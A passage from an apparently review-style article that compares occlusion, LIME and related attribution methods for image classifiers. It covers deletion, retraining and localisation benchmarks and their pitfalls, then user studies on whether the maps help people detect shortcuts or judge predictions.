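| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 |
| Random map | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
| Centre map | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 |

Occlusion had a worse deletion score than the random map on both networks, and LIME and RISE also did worse than the random map on VGG16. All three had far better insertion scores than the random map, so their maps contained information.

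The settings may explain part of occlusion's poor result. In Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments, occlusion with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8 scored 0.142 on deletion with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.192 here. RISE's score differed less between the two studies, at 0.108 and 0.130.

A 7 × 7 grid always needs 50 runs, one for each patch and one for the original image, and its patches get larger as the image grows, so the map loses detail. Keeping the patch size fixed preserves detail, but the number of runs then grows with the image's area.

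| Width of the image in pixels | Patch width with a 7 × 7 grid | Perturbed images with 32-pixel patches, no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 224 | 32 | 49 |
| 2,048 | 293 | 4,096 |
| 8,192 | 1,170 | 65,536 |

LIME uses 1,000 runs regardless of image size, but larger images need more superpixels. An image 8,192 pixels wide would need about 67,000 superpixels to keep them as small as on a 224-pixel photograph, and an ordinary regression would then need at least that many perturbed images.

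Danese and colleagues measured the loss of detail on artificial scenes containing a small checkerboard that their networks had learned to detect. They used the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest-ranked pixel lies inside the target. WaFR's highest-ranked pixel was inside the checkerboard in at least 99.5% of scenes at every image size. With about the same number of runs, its lead over occlusion grew from 53 percentage points at 512 pixels to 99 at 8,192. Its lead over LIME stayed between 51 and 65 points, perhaps because a superpixel can follow the checkerboard's border even in a very large image.

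The largest images were microscope slides of lymph nodes, up to 5.5 billion pixels each, on which experts had outlined the tumours. Occlusion with 32-pixel patches would need about 5.4 million runs for a slide of that size. On one slide, occlusion took 0.6 seconds for its 50 runs. Danese and colleagues estimated 6,390 seconds for 1,000 LIME runs and 38,691 seconds for 4,096 RISE runs. The classifier has to reprocess a tile of the slide only if the mask covers part of it, so part of the difference comes from how much earlier computation each method could reuse.

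Smaller patches made occlusion's top-ranked tile more reliable but its overall ranking worse. For a second slide classifier, the researchers also hid every 224-pixel tile in turn, which took a median of 18,299 runs. The top-ranked tile was at least half tumour on all ten slides, compared with about a fifth of them for the 7 × 7 grid. But the AUROC, the chance that a tumour tile ranks above a nearby healthy one, fell from 0.696 to 0.561. This is probably because hiding one tile leaves plenty of tumour visible, so most tumour tiles get almost no credit.

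How the researchers handled hidden tiles also affected the occlusion maps. The first slide classifier normally discards tiles without visible tissue, so hiding a tile removes it from the input. When the researchers instead kept hidden tiles in the input with their content blurred, the rank correlation between the two versions of the maps fell as low as −0.59.

### When the test repeats the explanation's error

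A deletion test hides regions with a fill, as occlusion and LIME do, so an error caused by the fill can appear in both the explanation and the test. Suppose a photograph shows a dog under a blue sky, and the class score for "dog" is 0.9. Removing the dog lowers the score by 0.3. Losing the blue sky would not in itself change the score, but filling it with grey makes it resemble something from another class, which lowers the score by 0.5.

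| Fill | Nothing hidden | Dog hidden | Sky hidden | Both hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A fill without side effects | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Occlusion with a grey patch incorrectly ranks the sky first. In a deletion test with grey fill, where lower is better, this ranking scores 0.45 and the correct one 0.55. With the other fill, the correct ranking scores better, at 0.675 compared with 0.825.

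Occlusion is especially close to this kind of test, because the test also starts by hiding one region and recording the drop. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search for the removal order with the best score would produce a result related to an occlusion map. However, using the same fill for the map and the test doesn't guarantee an advantage. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainted maps scored better than grey-filled ones even though their deletion test used grey.

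The random map's deletion scores show a second problem. Removing scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture unlike anything in the training data, so the class score collapses early even if the pixels were unimportant. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masks to a pixel-removal test for this reason. It concludes that the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated pixels look unfamiliar. Occlusion and LIME remove whole blocks, which may distort the picture less in this way, so the test can favour a scattered map over an occlusion or LIME map.

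A more natural fill reduces the problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared occlusion, LRP and integrated gradients, using simple inpainting to fill the gaps. Integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but then the curve levelled off. The review links that early fall to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that mislead a network. It found no similar effect with occlusion or LRP.

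Danese and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with ROAD, a removal test that uses noisy linear imputation as its fill. On ResNet-50, occlusion had the worst score of the seven competing methods they tested this way (0.266, compared with 0.148 for PartitionSHAP), so the fill alone doesn't explain its weak deletion score. The fill did change the outcome in another experiment, on photographs of industrial defects, where a version of WaFR without its regression step beat the full version when the fill was grey but lost to it under ROAD.

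*Decoupling pixel flipping and occlusion strategy for consistent XAI benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) addresses this dependence by treating the removal test and the fill separately. A benchmark can apply the idea by scoring every map with several fills, including some that the explanation didn't use. In the dog example, a second fill would expose the error. A benchmark can also vary the order of removal. Klotz and colleagues raised the reliability of iterative removal on BigEarthNet from 0.61 to 0.75 by switching from black to mean fill and removing the least important segments first. Changing the fill alone raised it only to 0.64.

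### Retraining after the pixels are gone

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which the network learns to expect the holes.

1. Make an attribution map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images, and repeat for other shares.

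If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't extract from the remaining pixels. The new network was trained on images with the same fill, so the drop can't be explained merely by the holes being absent from its training data.

The 2018 paper trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to cover eight methods, five shares and three repeats, so it used the small CIFAR-10 photographs instead of ImageNet. For occlusion and LIME, even making the maps is slow. At 100 images a second, maps for 1.3 million training photographs would take over a week with 50 network runs per photograph and about five months with LIME's 1,000.

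ROAR also measures a series of new networks, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, so its results reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the network being explained. If the original network recognises horses by a source tag, a faithful map highlights the tag. But a network retrained without the tags can learn to recognise the horses themselves, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. Redundant evidence has the same effect, since accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed, as the 2018 paper acknowledges.

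*GANMEX* explains why a classifier chose one class over another. It fills the occluded regions from a generated version of the image that belongs to the other class. Occlusion with this fill had the best overall ROAR result in the paper's comparison.

However, smooth maps may have an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and ROAD. Occlusion could benefit from this bias, because a wide patch makes its maps blurry. But its poor ROAD score on ResNet-50 shows that blur alone doesn't guarantee a good score.

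### Comparing maps with known evidence

Localisation tests check whether a map highlights a region chosen in advance, so they don't need to fill in removed pixels. Danese and colleagues used 100 photographs from VisA, a collection of images of manufactured items with marked defects. These photographs were 512 to 1,168 pixels wide, and the occlusion patches were about a seventh of that, or 73 to 167 pixels. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each map separated pixels inside the defect from those around it. They also measured the share of the map's positive credit that fell inside a box around the defect.

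| Map | AUROC on VisA | Share of credit in the box | Share when only the top 0.1% of pixels count | AUROC on tumour slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.769 | 0.237 | 0.248 | 0.625 |
| LIME | 0.656 | 0.056 | 0.413 | 0.744 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.585 | 0.608 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 0.949 |
| Random map | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.509 |
| Centre map | 0.688 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.564 |

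RISE had the highest AUROC of these maps on VisA but almost the lowest share of credit in the box. It also gives positive values to irrelevant regions, such as the 0.75 for grass in the two-dog example, and these add up over a whole image. Keeping only the top pixels removes most of this background. It also gives LIME a larger share than occlusion, although occlusion's share was four times as large as LIME's on the full maps.

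The centre map, which uses no classifier, had a higher AUROC than LIME on VisA. On smaller crops from the tumour slides it scored 0.681, compared with 0.568 for occlusion and 0.599 for LIME. Objects and lesions often lie near the middle of a picture, so a localisation score means little unless it is compared with the centre map's score.

Outlines also show where the object is, not what the classifier uses, so a faithful map can fail a localisation test. For example, if a classifier recognises scanned invoices by their identification code, a map that highlights the code is faithful but would fail a test that expected the table or the total. For pathology, Innani and colleagues separate two properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" if it gives a pathologist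 a useful understanding that fits medical knowledge.

The artificial checkerboard scenes are stronger evidence because Danese and colleagues kept only those in which the network gave the right answer both with and without the checkerboard, so the network must have responded to it. Planted shortcuts, such as the triggers that Zhao and colleagues used to test BayLIME, provide the same kind of evidence. But such marks are usually small and self-contained, so success with them doesn't show that a method can find evidence spread over a whole object.

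A grid of four photographs of different classes is closer to ordinary images. The network must recognise each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown alone, and the map for a class should put its credit in that class's quarter of the grid. Occlusion with patches of 64 pixels put 65.5% of its credit there, compared with 62.7% for LIME, 84.6% for KernelSHAP and 90.5% for WaFR. A random map would put 25% there.

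Medical benchmarks usually compare the map with an expert's markings. Chest X-rays are a common test case, as in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. The map's highest point lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

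Scores also depend on the type of finding. On X-rays from another hospital, the convolutional network's maps hit the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts but only 48.7% of findings overall. The heart is a large target in a predictable place, so a high score on it is weaker evidence of good localisation than it appears.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used eye tracking as another reference. It found that, on one measure, Grad-CAM matched where radiologists looked about as well as the radiologists matched each other. Neither X-ray result covers occlusion or LIME, and both measure agreement with experts rather than faithfulness.

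### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

Neither occlusion nor LIME was best overall in either study. Grad-CAM had the highest average on the overhead images, and on the tumour slides it located tumours better than WaFR, which had beaten occlusion and LIME. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so it can't replace occlusion or LIME for a black-box classifier. Among the methods that can, WaFR and PartitionSHAP had clearly better deletion scores than occlusion and LIME on ImageNet. Danese and colleagues designed WaFR, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison, but that concern doesn't apply to PartitionSHAP.

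Whether occlusion or LIME scores better depends on the measure and the images. Occlusion had the higher average on seven of Klotz and colleagues' ten measures, LIME had the higher average on two, and they nearly tied on iterative removal. LIME had better insertion scores on ImageNet. Occlusion located industrial defects better by AUROC, while LIME located tumours better on whole slides. The settings differed too much to combine these results. LIME used 15 superpixels in one study and 50 in the other, and only one study used overlapping occlusion patches.

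Changing only the network can reverse the ranking of LIME and occlusion. Danese and colleagues measured how well the credit assigned to randomly chosen patches predicted the drop in class score when those patches were hidden. With the same photographs and settings, LIME had the higher rank correlation on ResNet-50 (0.391 against 0.310), but occlusion had the higher one on VGG16 (0.440 against 0.388).

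## Studies of whether the explanations help people

Computing a map's deletion score doesn't involve people, so a good score doesn't establish that the map is useful to anyone. A more direct test is to compare how well people do a task, such as spotting a faulty classifier, with and without explanations. The people who rated DSEG-LIME's explanations had no such task, so their ratings measure only plausibility.

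### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known test of LIME with people comes from the paper that introduced the method. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's appearance.

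The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on two, a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

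| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase in mentions of snow. The paper doesn't report how many students changed their answers in each direction, but in the least favourable case 15 added snow and two dropped it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the fall in trust. The corresponding figure is 1.6% if seven students lost trust and none gained it, and 9% if ten lost it and three gained it.

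Even if both changes are real, LIME may not have been the only cause. The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. A second look gives students more time to notice the snow, and asking them the same questions again after showing them something new suggests to them that their answers should change. The experiment also had no good classifier for comparison, so the result would have looked the same if explanations made students suspicious of every classifier.

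The task was also easier than most real debugging. The shortcut the researchers had planted was plainly visible and accounted for both mistakes, and the participants knew enough about machine learning to suspect one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small.

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, list the LIME paper among studies that demonstrate a method without comparing it with a baseline. Their own experiment measured what people can find without maps. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal and planted biases in the animals' colour and rotation. Of the thirty people who studied a grid of pictures sorted by the classifier's score, 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% noticed the rotation bias. These rates are similar to the 44% of students who named snow before seeing LIME's explanations. An explanation method has to help people more than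 a sorted grid does to be worth the extra effort.

The larger experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues used text. In one, people recruited online compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on the posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion, because it relied on accidental features such as words in the posts' headers. The second, trained without many of those features, was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who saw explanations for six documents. They were good at picking the second classifier whichever type of explanation they saw, and did best with LIME and a set of documents chosen to cover the important words. In another experiment, people without machine learning knowledge used LIME to mark words for deletion, and the retrained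 classifiers did better on the web pages.

These experiments support LIME for text, but images are harder. Viewers have to work out whether a highlighted superpixel matters for its colour, texture or brightness, while a highlighted word such as "Posting" is enough to identify the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also left open how to choose a representative set of images, although the choice of documents made a large difference in the text experiment.

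### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky and wolf scenario with control groups and included occlusion among the explanation methods. They reasoned that people who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new pictures, so they tested participants' predictions instead of asking about trust.

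In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. Showing maps during the test could have given away the answers without teaching anyone how the classifier works. One group never saw maps. To check whether any map at all would make people more attentive, another group saw maps of eye-catching regions, computed without the classifier.

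The researchers call their measure utility. For each session it is

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{accuracy after training without maps}}$$

The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions and the combined utility, where a utility of 1 means that the maps made no difference. About 240 people took part in each task, roughly 30 per group.

| Task | Accuracy without maps | Accuracy with occlusion | Utility of occlusion | Utility of maps that ignore the classifier | Highest utility |
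| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 75% | 1.22 | 0.95 | 1.34 (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 83% | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.13 (two gradient methods) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 55% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 (a gradient method) |

Occlusion maps significantly helped people predict the output of the husky and wolf classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples in that task, so recognising the animals was not enough to predict its answers. Separate groups did the task with and without maps, which makes this better evidence than the 2016 experiment that a map can reveal a visible shortcut. But Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, so the result is not direct evidence about LIME.

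Occlusion's gain on the leaf task was not statistically significant, although three gradient methods did help there. None of the six methods helped on the fox task, which used two classes that the network often confused.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when people need to know what the classifier detects as well as which part of the image it uses. People can easily name snow when a map highlights the background, but a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the three tasks also differed in their classifiers and in how much people already knew, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

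The researchers also compared utility with faithfulness, as measured by the deletion score, and found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship. A method with a better deletion score may therefore be no more useful to people.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Someone who receives a single prediction often only needs to know whether to accept it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs with a network's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. About half of the participants saw ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw photographs of dog breeds. A third of the photographs contained small changes designed to mislead the network.

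One group of participants saw only the classifier's confidence. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third also saw a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class a high score. A fourth group saw a map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier, and a fifth saw three similar training photographs from the predicted class.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
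| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation was the method in the study most similar to occlusion and LIME, which were not tested. Like them, it alters the image and measures how the classifier's score changes. On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

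The results were better for unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted easy and hard cases by how often they occur, and found that people who saw only the classifier's confidence decided correctly 84.8% of the time, compared with up to 88.8% for people who also saw a map. But the map of the most prominent object also helped, so some of the benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object.

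On the altered dog photographs, maps and similar photographs tended to make people over-rely on the network, accepting its labels even when they were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the maps usually covered a broad part of the dog without identifying the feature that distinguished one breed from another.

The study also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM decided correctly 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar photographs did so 76.7% of the time. The groups were very small and no experts worked without explanations, so the result can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed them.

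In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, but not occlusion or LIME. In one task, people judged whether a single prediction of a bird's species was correct, without seeing the species names. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if half of the predictions were correct, people would be right 52.6% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

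In another task, people saw a map for each of four possible classes, again without the class names, and chose which class was correct. With Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they chose correctly 51.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks. But their study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing relevant to judge. The results therefore show that people believed many wrong predictions when they saw a map, but not whether the map made them more likely to do so.

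### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

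The experiment compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone. SmoothGrad makes an attribution map by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. The third shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. Participants said whether they would recommend deploying the classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

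| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods led people to reject the faulty classifiers without a warning, and that only TCAV did with one. With or without a warning, the median rating from SmoothGrad users was one point lower for the faulty classifier than for the sound one, while the median from people without explanations was at least as high for the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad seems to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier.

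In an earlier experiment, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), 54 people assessed dog classifiers using predicted labels and gradient-based maps. Schuessler and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely mainly on predictions to reason about a model.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested four gradient-based methods without participants, partly on X-rays of hands. When an image contained a hospital tag that the network used, the maps highlighted it. But they also highlighted tags that a network didn't use, which could cause a false alarm. If the tag was absent, the maps gave little indication that the network relied on such tags. The maps also didn't reliably show that a network was using a blurred background.

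Neither part of the study tested occlusion or LIME. These methods might cause fewer false alarms, because hiding a tag that the classifier ignores should barely change the class score if the fill has no side effects. They would have the same difficulty with images without the tag, because there would be nothing to hide. LIME could also miss a blurred background, because its default fill replaces each blurred superpixel with an even smoother area.

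*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It uses computation to compare explanations from networks that have a shortcut with explanations from networks that don't. A program may detect a consistent difference between the two sets, but a person who sees maps from only one network may not notice anything unusual.

### Clinicians and other professionals

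Much of the research on professional users comes from medicine. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change.

These counts cover many explanation methods, so they are not evidence for LIME or occlusion in particular. More trust is also not always an improvement, since a convincing map can increase trust in a wrong diagnosis. In one study, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps. Measuring how much the maps contributed would require a comparison with the same predictions but no maps.

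*Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* used LIME with superpixels, and dermatologists' ratings of interpretability rose from 2.8 to 4.3 out of 5 when they received attributions. The ratings show that dermatologists liked having the attributions, but not that they diagnosed more cancers correctly. The review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison of experts' markings with LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM maps of a COVID-19 scan. This comparison measures how well the maps agree with the experts' markings, and it also doesn't test whether the maps help the experts.

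Over-reliance is a particular concern because clinicians may have little time to check a prediction. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a study by Ihongbe and colleagues in which clinicians viewed explanations positively, and the explanations' usefulness depended on factors including clarity, mental effort and the possible risk of over-reliance. The review recommends treating explanations as supporting information, not as proof that a system is safe. To measure over-reliance on LIME, researchers could give clinicians wrong predictions with and without LIME maps and count how often the clinicians follow the predictions in each case. None of the clinical results above includes this comparison.

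### The case for debugging by developers

Defenders of attribution maps can argue that many of these experiments test the wrong use. A map shows which regions affect a class score, but not whether the class is correct. For example, LIME's explanation of "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard of an acoustic guitar. Maps are better suited to helping a developer check whether a classifier uses something it shouldn't.

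*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) assumes the intended user is a developer and treats the husky and wolf experiment as a test of debugging. Developers can choose which images to examine, repeat the explanation with another segmentation or fill, and edit a suspicious region. For example, the researchers who found the source tag on horse pictures pasted it onto a car. A misleading map may only lead a developer to run an unnecessary experiment, but it may contribute to a wrong diagnosis when a clinician relies on it.

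*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* used LIME to check whether the tumour predictions of Prima, a system for interpreting brain MRI scans, depended on the tumour. The study hid small blocks of the scan by dropping their tokens, as Jain and colleagues had done with photographs, and fitted LIME's linear model to the logits.

Some medical experts would also limit the role of explanations in decisions about individual patients. Innani and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current methods often offer false hope at that level. They also cite a panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers that considered performance and generalisability essential but explanations only recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations help people question models and analyse failures, and contribute strongly to trust in high-stakes uses, but should not be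 a universal requirement.

The experiments support part of the defenders' case. Occlusion helped people understand a classifier with a visible background shortcut, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects. But their motivating example is about a developer, an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis from a hospital tag. She has no reason to suspect the tag, and if none of the images she checks contains one, the maps won't show it, even to an expert.

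In a convincing test, researchers would give developers several classifiers, some sound and some with different hidden shortcuts. One group of developers would use LIME or occlusion, and the other would spend the same time looking at predictions and editing images. The researchers would then count the shortcuts each group found and the sound classifiers it wrongly rejected.
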